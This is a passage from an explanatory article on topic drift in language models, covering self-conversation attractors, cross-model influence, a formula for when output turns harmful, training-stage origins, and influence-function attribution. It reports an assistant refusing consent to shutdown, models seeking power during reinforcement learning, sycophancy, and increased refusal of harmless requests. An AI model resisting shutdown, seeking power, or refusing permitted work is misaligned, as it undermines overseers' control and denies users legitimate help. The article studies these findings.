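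The replies also differed in ways a reader could recognise. Ko and Geiping had another model rate them for traits on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.331 for commentary on the conversation itself, almost three times the score of the next-highest model, Qwen 3.5. Grok 4.1 scored lowest for agreement with its partner, at 0.123, while Nemotron scored 0.837.

### When different models talk to each other

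Ko and Geiping paired different models to see whether one could lead the other away from its usual endpoint, which is where it ends up when talking to a copy of itself. They measured how far each model moved towards its partner's usual endpoint, on a scale from 0 (no movement towards it) to 1 (all the way).

GPT-4.1 nano moved furthest, with an average of 0.665, and Claude Haiku least, with 0.266. Across 17 pairs, the models ended on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. Two small OpenAI models closed 68.0% of the gap between them, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly further apart than before.

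Some of this movement would appear even if the models ignored each other. If one debate happens to end at an unusual point for a model, the next will probably end at a more typical one, which is often in the partner's direction. This would also make models with more variable endpoints seem easier to move. The trait ratings partly avoid this problem. Compared with when they were paired with copies of themselves, models commented on the conversation more when paired with Claude Haiku and flattered more when paired with GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5.

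GPT-4.1 nano had the same parameters in every debate and only its partner's replies changed, so any difference in where it ended up must have come from the conversation. But Claude Haiku hardly moved, which shows that the input does not affect all models equally.

Ko and Geiping also asked the models for their opinion on the topic after each turn. With neutral roles, each model settled at its own level of support and stayed there. Evidently, a leaning can level off long before it dominates the conversation.

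### Which models reach the spiritual state

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, also studied conversations without a task. They had seven models each hold five conversations with a copy of themselves. Each conversation used the same open-ended prompt, opened with "Hello!" and ran for sixty messages, thirty from each speaker.

| Settled in the spiritual state | Mostly stayed in earlier phases |
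|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-4.1 nano |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | |

The four models on the left reached the spiritual state in the first half of the conversation and remained in it. They come from four developers, so the state is not unique to Claude.

The method probably exaggerates the agreement, because the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted stretches of each conversation into six phases taken from earlier descriptions of the bliss attractor. These phases run from the opening to spiritual language and then to bare symbols, so none of them would have fitted a conversation that drifted towards a very different obsession. The researchers also mapped the messages by their numerical similarity, as Ko and Geiping had done, and the conversations that reached the spiritual state occupied a different region of the map. This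 supports the judge's classification, but it does not show how similar the conversations were in subject.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues conclude that the attractor reflects the dynamics of dialogue itself and not a particular model or prompt. This is difficult to accept given their own results, because all seven models had the same kind of dialogue and three did not settle in the spiritual state. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 even come from the same developer.

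In the debates, GPT-4.1 nano followed its partners more than any other model did, but two copies of it talking to each other did not drift into the spiritual state. Sensitivity to the conversation is therefore not enough to cause the drift if neither speaker starts with a leaning toward that state.

### What the drift does to later answers

A theme that dominates a conversation can also affect the model's later answers on other subjects. Lopez-Sola and colleagues asked each model new questions with and without a finished conversation placed before them, and compared the answers. With the conversation included, the models were more likely to endorse the idea that nature is conscious and less likely to explain the world mechanistically.

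They then tested 300 harmful requests in the same way. The share of safe answers rose sharply for Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, somewhat for Grok, and hardly at all for GPT-4.1 nano. The two Claude models had answered nearly everything safely to begin with. On 250 harmless requests that only look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, Gemini and DeepSeek refused no more often than before, but Grok refused about six times as often.

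Conversations that had reached the spiritual state raised safety more than those that had not. But the first group came mostly from Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek and the second mostly from GPT-4.1 nano and Grok, so differences between the models could explain the result, as Lopez-Sola and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that a conversation about arithmetic made DeepSeek safer, which suggests that much of the benefit has little to do with spirituality. The change in the later answers is more relevant to topic drift, because it shows that a theme can persist after the exchange that produced it, as long as the text remains in the input.

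### Conversations with people

Similar drift can occur when a person takes the place of the second copy. In 2025 Adele Lopez, a contributor to LessWrong, collected cases in which a person's long conversations with a chatbot, often GPT-4o, had turned to spirals, recursion and the chatbot's supposed awakening. Lopez called the ideas these conversations shared "spiralism". The spirals resemble those Claude Opus 4 sent to its copy, though most of the cases involved another company's model.

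Cases like these cannot show how often such drift happens, since nobody collects the long conversations that stayed on the subject. They also leave it unclear whether the user or the model led the conversation to the new topic. A user who responds with delight to a model's mystical remark reinforces the theme, just as another copy of the model would. But it isn't drift if the model discusses mysticism because the user asked for it.

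Larger records of conversations offer firmer evidence. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, analysed chat logs that a group at Stanford had collected from 19 people who reported psychological harm. The logs contained 207,443 chatbot replies in 3,278 conversations, with worrying messages labelled. The best predictor of a worrying reply was the share of earlier messages that were worrying (odds ratio 4.7). A worrying message from the user just before the reply had an odds ratio of 2.7. Conversation length had almost no effect once both were taken into account (1.04).

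This is close to what compounding predicts, since the theme should grow with the amount of it already in the conversation rather than with the number of turns. But the same pattern could also arise because some users bring the same preoccupation to every message. Their conversations would contain a large share of worrying messages both early and late, whether or not the earlier ones caused the later ones. Johnson and Huo argue that the ranking of the three odds ratios rules out such explanations, but the ranking is weak evidence for this because an odds ratio for a share and one for a yes-or-no event measure different things.

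### A formula for the turning point

The same two physicists devised a formula for predicting when a chatbot's output will turn from acceptable to harmful. The journal *Patterns* published their work on 8 October 2026, according to Radio Santa Fe's *Crean una fórmula matemática que anticipa cuándo la inteligencia artificial puede volverse* (2026). Whoever uses the formula defines "harmful", so in principle they could substitute any unwanted theme.

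The formula uses dot products to compare three lists of numbers from a late stage of the model's computation. *P* represents the conversation so far, *B* typical acceptable phrases and *D* typical harmful ones. A dot product multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds up the results. It is large when the lists point in similar directions, and it also grows with the size of the numbers.

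If *P*·*D* is greater than *P*·*B*, the model produces harmful text immediately. Otherwise it starts with an acceptable phrase, which joins the conversation and changes the comparison for the next one. The model draws on each part of the conversation with a weight that grows exponentially with its dot product with the latest phrase. After *n* acceptable phrases, harmful text becomes the stronger candidate when

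*n* (*B*·*D* − *B*·*B*) exp(*B*·*B*) > (*P*·*B* − *P*·*D*) exp(*P*·*B*)

The left side is what the new phrases contribute towards harmful text, and the right side is the original conversation's preference for acceptable text. Solving for *n* gives the turning point:

*n*\* = (*P*·*B* − *P*·*D*) / (*B*·*D* − *B*·*B*) × exp(*P*·*B* − *B*·*B*)

For example, let *P*·*B* be 0.5, *P*·*D* 0.2, *B*·*B* 0.7 and *B*·*D* 0.8. Then *n*\* is 0.3/0.1 × exp(−0.2), or about 2.5, and the output turns after three acceptable phrases. If *B*·*D* is smaller than *B*·*B*, acceptable text reinforces itself and the output never turns.

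Each acceptable phrase can move a conversation closer to harmful text, with no visible change for a while before the output becomes harmful. The compounding of a single theme would not explain this delay. A similar process could explain the phases in Claude's conversations, with talk of consciousness making later talk of bliss more likely, but testing that would require access to the numbers inside Claude.

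*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) also shows that the earlier conversation can move the turning point. Adding content that resembles the harmful phrases makes it come earlier, and adding opposing content delays it. The second finding describes the pull back to the task in more detail.

The tests are much more modest than the idea. Johnson and Huo put three provocative questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, to seven models. The formula correctly predicted in 19 of 21 cases whether the output would turn immediately or later. Excluding two cases that were too close to call, it was right in 18 of 19. Predicting this broad category is much less precise than predicting the exchange at which a conversation will go wrong. The largest model had 12 billion parameters, and the smallest was GPT-2, which had no post-training.

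In the earlier tests on six small models, the formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, but always predicting an immediate turn would have been right in 13. The analysis of the Stanford logs tested a broader prediction, that earlier harmful content makes more of it likely. It did not test the formula itself, because it used labels on the messages and not the model's internal numbers. Johnson and Huo had derived the broader prediction from a first version, *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), before the logs became public.

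### Why it is this theme

Compounding explains how a theme can grow from almost nothing to most of a conversation. But it applies equally to any theme, so it cannot explain why copies of Claude end up discussing cosmic unity rather than chess or the weather.

The opening of a conversation may determine where it drifts. Bowman came close to testing this by accident when he tried to reproduce a style that other people had drawn from Claude, which combined prophecies about the end of the world with the look of a computer terminal. He put instructions and opening messages calling for that style into many conversations, but he got almost none of it, and the bliss state kept appearing instead. Bowman said that a prompt can steer the copies elsewhere, but that they usually end in the bliss state if they are left to discuss a subject.

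The remaining possible explanation is something in the model's weights, its trained parameters. Different models given the same opening and number of turns end in different places, and the conversation cannot explain that difference because the models produce the conversation. Fish said that other Claude models show the behaviour to varying degrees and in somewhat different forms, which also suggests that training matters. Bowman warned against reading much into such comparisons, since the models differ in their pretraining text and in every part of their fine-tuning.

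Models from four developers reach the spiritual state, which is compatible with this view. Their pretraining text overlaps, and all four developers reward some form of helpful and agreeable conversation. Either the shared text or the similar rewards could give the models the same leaning.

To test compounding more directly, researchers could let two copies talk for twenty turns, rewrite the messages to remove the spiritual theme while keeping their length and tone, and then let the copies continue. If the theme grows because it is in the input, its frequency should fall to roughly its starting level and then climb again at the same pace. If the theme returns immediately, either the leaning must be much stronger than assumed or the tone alone must be enough to bring the theme back.

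Most of the other cases of drift appeared too early for compounding to have had much effect. Hamilton and Mimno's lighthouses appeared in stories that models wrote in response to a single short prompt, and the strange replies to under-trained tokens came in the first answer. Compounding could make goblins recur within a long answer, but it cannot explain why GPT-5.4 mentioned them so much more often than GPT-5.2, because both models take their own earlier text as input in the same way.

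## Whether the tendency enters before or after the model becomes an assistant

If drift comes from the pretraining text, a base model should already show it, and assistants built from that model should inherit it. If drift comes from rewards, the base model should raise the subject at an ordinary rate, and the rate should climb during post-training. Two assistants trained with different rewards from the same base model should then drift to different subjects.

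Comparing a model before and after post-training seems an easy way to decide between these explanations, but a base model has no single way of writing. Its average output mixes the styles of accountants, novelists and forum members, and a tendency that belongs to one of them can disappear in the average. Suppose that one in 10,000 of a base model's answers is in the voice of a playful mentor, and that 5% of those answers mention goblins. The mentors then contribute

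0.0001 × 0.05 = 0.000005

or five goblin answers per million. If post-training makes the model write as a playful mentor all the time, the rate becomes 5%, although the model has learned nothing new about goblins. The tendency was latent in the base model, which would have shown it to anyone who gave it the start of a conversation with a playful mentor.

A fair comparison therefore needs both models to write the same kind of text. Juzek and Ward came close when they had two versions of Llama continue the same scientific abstracts. Conversations are harder to compare because a base model has not learned the format that marks a text as a chat. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), a study of a small Qwen model, reports that the base model produced gibberish in the chat format, so it got plain-text prompts while the assistant got chat prompts. On questions that invited the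 model to reflect on itself, the rate of the word "philosophy" was 34% for the assistant and below the 9% noise level for the base model. The rate of "experience" was 15% for the base model and 35% for the assistant, which suggests that post-training amplified a way of talking that already existed. But the prompts differed too, and nobody has repeated the comparison with a few plain-text example exchanges to show the base model what to do.

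### A questionnaire before and after post-training

Lopez-Sola and colleagues, whose dialogue experiments found the spiritual state in four models, also compared one base model with the assistant trained from it. They used the Primals Inventory, a psychological questionnaire about what kind of place the world is. Its eighteen items, each scored from 0 to 5, form four scales: Good, Safe, Enticing (worth exploring) and Alive (animate and intentional rather than mechanical). The human range comes from the answers of 5,171 adults.

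Before post-training, Llama 3.1 70B scored slightly below the human range on Enticing and within it on the other three scales. After post-training, its scores on those three were significantly lower and all below the human range, while its Enticing score did not change significantly.

These three findings overlap. The Good scale uses fifteen of the eighteen items, including all the Safe and Enticing items and two of the Alive items. Since Enticing hardly changed, the fall in Good must come mostly from items that also lowered Safe and Alive. The base model's human-like scores are also ambiguous. A model that picked answers at random would average 2.5 on every scale, which could fall within the human range without reflecting any view of the world.

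The study also compared only one pair of models, which is weak evidence about whether other models change in the same way. The researchers gave the questionnaire to the base model twenty times and to the assistant ten times, so the difference between these two models is probably not due to chance. But the comparison cannot identify what caused the difference, because Meta's post-training combined example answers, selection by a reward model, safety training and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that a model trained to anticipate harm in requests may come to describe the world as less safe, and they propose testing this at each stage of an open model's training. Even that test would not measure topic drift, because the questionnaire records how a model answers when asked about the world, not what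 it brings up unasked.

### How the theme changed between Claude models

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview compares what successive Claude models discuss when given no subject. For each model, Anthropic ran 200 conversations in which two copies talked for thirty turns after an instruction such as "You may act freely in this open-ended context", then identified each conversation's main topic.

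| Model | Most common theme | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performative aspects of the exchange | 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty, mostly about its own experience | 50% |

Consciousness was the main topic in fewer than 5% of conversations for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The endings also changed. Opus 4.1 reached the spiritual bliss state in 32% of its conversations, while 57% of Opus 4.6's shrank to single emoji and 55% of Mythos Preview's ended in coherent but circular talk about being unable to stop.

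According to the card, the bliss state disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards, but Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 settled into it. The prompts differed, and the definitions probably did too. Anthropic describes strings of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, while the other team also counted quieter meditative language.

The conversation alone cannot explain the change of theme, because the set-up stayed the same. The change also counts against a simple version of the text explanation, because web text as a whole does not change enough between model generations to explain a fall from 72% to under 5%, unless the developer selects or writes documents related to the theme.

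But the change of theme does not show that post-training was the cause, because the pretraining text changed too, and Anthropic has not published a comparison that varies only one of them. Anthropic's constitution, a document describing Claude's intended character, makes the effects of pretraining and post-training even harder to separate. It calls Claude's sentience or moral status uncertain, which closely matches Mythos Preview's main theme, and Anthropic uses it at various stages of training. The theme could therefore come from training on the constitution early, late or both.

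The change may also be smaller than it looks from the labels. One Claude Opus 4 conversation opened with a question about what kind of consciousness or experience the other copy had. A Mythos Preview conversation opened with "What's your experience like right now?" and a request for an unrehearsed answer. Both openings are about an AI's inner life, so the subject may have lasted through several generations while the attitude towards it changed from celebration to doubt.

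### Following a habit through open checkpoints

Some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, so outsiders can see when a tendency appears without comparing different generations of models. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI are the most useful for this because the institute also releases the training data.

The Alignment Forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes the test most like Anthropic's, in which copies of OLMo talked to each other at successive training checkpoints. After supervised fine-tuning, the copies repeated empty assistant phrases word for word. After DPO, they wrote programming tutorials and fantasy fiction. Early in reinforcement learning, they discussed physics and gene editing, but by step 2,300 four of the five conversations had turned into messages such as "(Just being. Together.)" with a leaf emoji.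 The final model had no single dominant theme.

The post suggests that long conversations take a model so far from its training examples that it falls back into "base model mode". That may explain the repetition, but not the themes, which changed between checkpoints that all descend from the same base model. However, with only five conversations per checkpoint, the difference between four meditative endings and two could easily be chance.

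The lighthouse stories also point to post-training. Hamilton and Mimno searched OLMo 3's training data and found "Elias" 4.0 times per million words in the fiction used for pretraining and 52.7 times per million in the stories used for post-training. Stories with at least one of eleven typical words, including "Elias" and "lighthouse", made up 3.0% of the stories in the fine-tuning data, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. The motif was most common in the stages that teach a model which answers are better. However, these counts describe the training data, not what each checkpoint wrote. Hamilton and Mimno also counted only the accepted stories in the preference data, so the rejected ones may have used the motif just as often.

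The largest checkpoint study concerns sycophancy, which is giving in to a user's opinion without new evidence. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 open models. In one test, a user described putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy and asked whether this was wrong. Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves so that every checkpoint started from the same position. The user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark, and they measured how much more often the model dropped its verdict after the disagreement than after the neutral remark.

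In most of the models, the tendency was present before post-training. For OLMo-3 7B, disagreement raised the chance of dropping the verdict by 24 percentage points at the end of the first pretraining stage, and by 59 points after 2,000 steps of midtraining, when the developer added data containing instructions. In Apertus, a Swiss model, the effect stayed small until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 10 to 27 points. Across the models, post-training typically raised or lowered the effect by about 11 points.

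Huang and Cai tried to predict from earlier checkpoints which questions would make a released model give in to pressure, after allowing for answers that change without any pressure. For Tülu-3 8B, the model's own checkpoint after preference training removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while a sibling trained differently from the same base model removed only 19%. Across six released models, the base model removed at most 15% in the main comparison.

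In the same way, pretraining could determine how readily a model drifts off topic, and post-training could determine which prompts trigger the drift. This is a conjecture, since giving in to a user and raising an unrelated subject are different behaviors. The OLMo result also makes "before" harder to define, because a base model that has read instructions and answers during midtraining has already learned something about being an assistant.

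Post-training can strengthen a habit at one stage and weaken it at another. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tracks OLMo-3's tendency to seek things that are useful for almost any goal, such as power or resources. The tendency appeared in 25% of 76 tasks after supervised fine-tuning, 38% after DPO and 46% early in reinforcement learning. By the end it had fallen to about 12%, a figure inferred from the paper's count of changed tasks. Testing only the first and last of these checkpoints would wrongly suggest that rewards had steadily suppressed the habit. In *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), habits that Tülu 3 learned in fine-tuning grew or shrank in later stages, and the researchers could not predict which, but the habits generally did not disappear.

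*Not X, but When* found that both fine-tuning and preference training tended to make the Mandarin "not X, but Y" construction more frequent. It also found that three of five reward models scored the construction higher than the same content in reverse order, even where the correction was unnecessary, which may explain the increase. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), by contrast, social stereotypes hardly changed. The overall score of a small OLMo 2 model was 0.591 after fine-tuning, 0.599 after DPO and 0.594 after 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning. That test compares the probabilities a model gives to prepared sentences, so it could miss a change in what the model writes about.

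### Crossing base models with post-training recipes

Checkpoints show when a habit changes, but each model has only one pretraining history. To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, researchers need to put different base models through the same post-training and the same base model through different post-training.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) examined whether 32 cognitive biases in language models come from pretraining or fine-tuning. One such bias is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in a question shifts the answer. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, and repeated every combination with three random seeds. The models' biases were more alike when they shared a base model than when they shared instruction data. A standard measure of how well groups separate,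 which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.104 for models grouped by pretraining and 0.028 for models grouped by instruction data.

Both values are low, so even the better grouping separates the models only weakly. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, which could contribute to what the study attributes to pretraining. The result held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned. But the main experiment used only example answers, so it did not test rewards.

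A similar design gave nearly the opposite result for opinions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four base models on two datasets and asked them 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. When they trained a Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38. On Alpaca, a set of synthetic tasks, it rose by only 0.01, and supportive answers became more common. Most of the WildChat change came within the first tenth of training. Standard preference training then had little effect on the model's opinions, because the better and worse answers in each pair usually took the same position. Preference training did change the model's opinions when the researchers made pairs in which the two answers took different positions.

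The two studies are compatible if post-training mainly changes the behaviors its data cover. WildChat contains many discussions of opinion, whereas few example answers show a model how to treat an irrelevant number. Harmless subjects fall somewhere in between, because example answers often discuss them, but usually because a user asked.

An experiment on topic drift would need several base models with the same size and architecture, trained on text that differs only in how often a chosen subject appears. Each would go through several post-training recipes, for example one with example answers only, one with a reward for accuracy and one with a reward for playfulness. Three base models, three recipes and three random seeds make 27 assistants. The researchers would then count how often each assistant raises the subject unasked and fit

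ln(odds) = *m* + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *c*ᵢⱼ

where *m* is the overall level, *a*ᵢ the effect of base model *i*, *b*ⱼ the effect of recipe *j*, and *c*ᵢⱼ whatever is peculiar to that combination. Large differences in *a* would support the text explanation, and large differences in *b* the rewards explanation. A large *c* would mean that a recipe brings out the subject only in certain base models, as one would expect if it selects a character that only some of them have learned.

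The choice of odds matters. Suppose that a reward multiplies the odds by 25 whatever the base model.

| Base model | Recipe without the reward | Recipe with the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Subject rare in the text | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| Subject ten times more common | 0.2% | 4.8% |

The reward multiplies the odds by the same factor in both base models, so *c* is zero, and the text and the reward contribute independently. The reward's effect seems far larger in the second model than in the first when it is measured in percentage points.

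Rare subjects also require large samples. At a rate of 0.02%, 10,000 answers would contain about two mentions, and finding a hundred would take half a million answers. The researchers should also test long conversations, because a leaning can be too weak to detect in single answers, and test the base models by prompting them with example dialogues in plain text to look for latent tendencies.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment on topic drift. Anthropic could run part of it without new pretraining by applying the post-training it used for Mythos Preview to the base model of Claude Sonnet 4. If consciousness again dominated about 72% of the conversations, the theme would have come from the base model. If the figure stayed below 5%, the newer post-training would be enough to remove the theme.

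## Whether drift can be traced to particular training documents

Even when a developer knows at which stage of training a model picked up a habit, millions of documents could be responsible. Data attribution is meant to narrow them down by estimating which training examples led to a given output or tendency. If it worked for topic drift, OpenAI could find the texts that taught its models to mention goblins, and Anthropic could find the ones that led its models to talk about cosmic unity.

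### Removing a document and training again

Ideally, a developer would test a document's influence by removing it from the training data, retraining the model from scratch and comparing the two models. If the new model mentions goblins less often, the document contributed to the habit.

Researchers cannot test every document by retraining the model without it. C4, a public collection of English web text, contains 365 million passages. If each retraining took only a day, testing the passages one after another would take a million years. Researchers would also have to repeat each retraining several times, because two models trained on the same text in a different order end up slightly different, and that difference could easily exceed the effect of one document.

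Removing a whole group of documents takes much less compute than removing them one at a time, because the model is retrained only once. Tice and colleagues did this with documents about AI, but their result cannot show which documents in the group were responsible.

### How an influence function estimates the answer

An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a model would behave if a given document had been left out of its training data. Statisticians introduced the idea in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017.

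The derivation starts from the goal of training, which is to find the parameters *θ* that minimise the average loss over *n* documents:

*J*(*θ*) = (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*z*ᵢ, *θ*)

The gradient of a loss, written ∇*L*, lists the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases. At the minimum, *θ*\*, every entry of ∇*J* is zero, because otherwise training could lower the loss further.

Now give one document, *z*, an extra weight *ε*, so that training minimises *J*(*θ*) + *ε L*(*z*, *θ*). Setting *ε* to −1/*n* cancels the document's share of the average, which has the same effect as removing it. The parameters move to a new minimum, where

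∇*J*(*θ*) + *ε* ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*) = 0

Call the movement *δ*. If it is small, ∇*J* at the new minimum is approximately *Hδ*. Here *H* is the Hessian, a table that records how much each entry of the gradient changes when each parameter changes. The document's own gradient hardly changes over such a short distance, so

*Hδ* + *ε* ∇*L*(*z*) ≈ 0

and, with *ε* = −1/*n*,

*δ* ≈ (1/*n*) *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

The last step turns this movement into a change in the output under investigation. If *z*′ is that output, its loss changes by about ∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ*δ*, which multiplies each parameter's movement by the corresponding slope and adds up the results. The factor 1/*n* is the same for every document, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Without it, the influence of *z* on *z*′ is

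*I*(*z*, *z*′) = ∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

A positive score means that removing *z* would raise the loss on *z*′, making that output less probable. The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the full training set constrains each parameter. Where the average loss curves steeply, removing one document moves the parameters very little.

### A model with one number

A small example shows how accurate the formula is. The training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 9, the model is a single number *θ*, and the loss on each training number *z* is ½(*θ* − *z*)². The total loss is lowest when *θ* is the mean of the data, which is 4.

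To estimate the effect of removing 9, the formula needs the gradient for 9, which is 4 − 9 = −5, and the Hessian, which is 1. The estimated movement is

*δ* ≈ ⅓ × 1 × (−5) ≈ −1.67

The formula therefore predicts that the model will move from 4 to 2.33. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5, so the predicted change is in the right direction but only two thirds as large as it should be.

The error comes from using the Hessian from before the 9 was removed. The 9 contributed a third of the curvature, so removing it leaves ⅔. Dividing −1.67 by ⅔ gives −2.5, the true movement. With *n* numbers, the true movement is (*θ*\* − *z*)/(*n* − 1) and the formula gives (*θ*\* − *z*)/*n*, so the estimate is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true value. That is 67% for three numbers and 99.9% for a thousand, so this error is negligible for one document among millions.

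The same example shows how a document can support one output and oppose another. The influence of 9 on the output 8 is (4 − 8) × (4 − 9) = 20, so 9 supports 8. Its influence on the output 1 is (4 − 1) × (4 − 9) = −15, so removing 9 would make the model better at predicting 1.

### What researchers approximate in a large model

Language models don't meet the formula's assumptions. Their training loss has many equally good minima instead of one, and developers usually stop training before the model reaches any of them. As a result, the Hessian may have no inverse.

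*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses a related matrix that always has an inverse. The score then instead estimates how the finished model would shift if one document received more weight while a penalty kept the model's outputs and parameters close to their present values. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions for neural networks are "a poor match" to actual retraining, and they expect the method to miss major reorganisations inside a model during training.

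The other obstacle is that the Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has 64 billion billion entries, far too many to store or invert. The solution that needs the least compute is to leave out the Hessian and measure how similar the two gradients are, which treats every parameter as equally easy to change.

TrackStar, a method from Google DeepMind, compresses each gradient and estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients. It gives less weight to gradient directions that all the test questions share, such as those that come from their fixed wording. It also scales every gradient to the same length, because long, irrelevant documents often have large gradients and would otherwise rank highest.

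EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) stays closer to the original formula. It treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature with two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries, while the two small matrices have two million in total. This approximation assumes that the inputs and the output gradients vary independently, and the eigenvalue correction corrects part of the resulting error.

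Most of this work analyses a single stage of training, but topic drift may depend on several. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) proposes an influence function for models trained in stages. In a test on a very small model trained in a single stage, EK-FAC, the approximation named in the title, gave better estimates than another method that needed about 120 times as much computation for each pair of texts.

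### The first searches through large training sets

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters. One of their test cases resembles topic drift towards an AI's inner life. In it, a user told an assistant that the experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. The assistant refused and said that it enjoyed living and learning.

For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which an AI named Hal seems lonely and pleads with a human crew to stay. Other influential passages described a man close to death in a desert and a person with chronic illnesses whose body parts argue with one another. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top passages, including one about bishops in colonial America, only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer.

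This is weak evidence that a large model draws on fictional characters when it plays the Assistant. The researchers computed the influence scores on a pretrained model, although a fine-tuned one gave the answer, and they could search only a fraction of the pretraining text. Readers can also easily see a connection once they know which passage scored highest, and a man facing a snake in the desert is not an obvious source for a chatbot's refusal.

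They also found that influence was spread over many passages rather than concentrated in a few, so a typical behaviour probably has no single source. A passage had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. If this also applies to habits, a text that mentions software bugs before gremlins would do much more to put gremlins into answers about software than a text that mentions them in the opposite order.

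Later studies turned to factual questions, where a reader can check whether a passage states the answer. In 2024 Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Documents supporting a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases, according to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026).

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4 and used TrackStar to rank all 365 million of its passages for each of 5,415 facts. For comparison, they also ranked the passages with BM25, a standard search method that counts shared words, giving rare words more weight, and uses no information about the model.

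They measured success by whether any of the ten highest-ranked passages stated the fact, and by how much one extra training step on a retrieved passage raised the probability of the correct answer.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |
| Gradient similarity, equal lengths | 39.3% | 1.95 points |
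| Gradient similarity, original lengths | 1.5% | 0.04 points |

Word matching was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but the passages TrackStar found changed the prediction more. In a smaller search through Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar selected. Chang and colleagues conclude that the texts that influence a model are often not the ones that contain the answer.

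However, the second measure favours gradient methods, because one extra training step moves the model along a passage's gradient, which is almost exactly what these methods calculate. The measure shows how the passage would change the finished model, but attribution requires knowing how the model would have turned out without training on that passage. Chang and colleagues chose this measure because retraining at that scale was infeasible.

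Many of the passages TrackStar retrieved make sense as indirect evidence. For the model's answer that the Munich Symphony Orchestra is in Germany, it retrieved a note about an Amsterdam orchestra. For Alemayehu Shumye, a little-known person who died in Addis Ababa, it retrieved a passage about someone else named Alemayehu, and the model may have guessed the place of death from the name. Other results were noise, such as a comedy podcast for the question of where Cadillac was founded.

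### Retraining without the relevant text

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues tested attribution against actual retraining. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and removed every sentence in which their filters detected it. They then trained two models from scratch, one on the full text and one on what remained. They tested attribution only on questions that the first model answered correctly and the second did not. The removed sentences had apparently made the difference on those questions, so a good attribution method should rank such sentences near the top.

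The models were small by current standards, and the largest had 356 million parameters and was trained on 5.6 billion tokens. Each question tested whether the model gave a correct sentence a higher probability than an incorrect one, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the results for the largest model and for K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction.

| Example of the pattern | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, pattern removed | Top-ten sentences with the pattern |
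|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 85.5% |
| "I'm not playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 50.9% |
| "Which girls ran?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50.4% |
| "The boy hurt himself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30.3% |

K-FAC did better than TrackStar and plain gradient similarity on all four patterns. For "The boy hurt himself", only 11.9% of the sentences that gradient similarity ranked highest contained the pattern. With word matching, 100% did, since matching the word "himself" is enough. Word matching did about as well as the best gradient method on questions like "Which girls ran?" and worse on the other two patterns.

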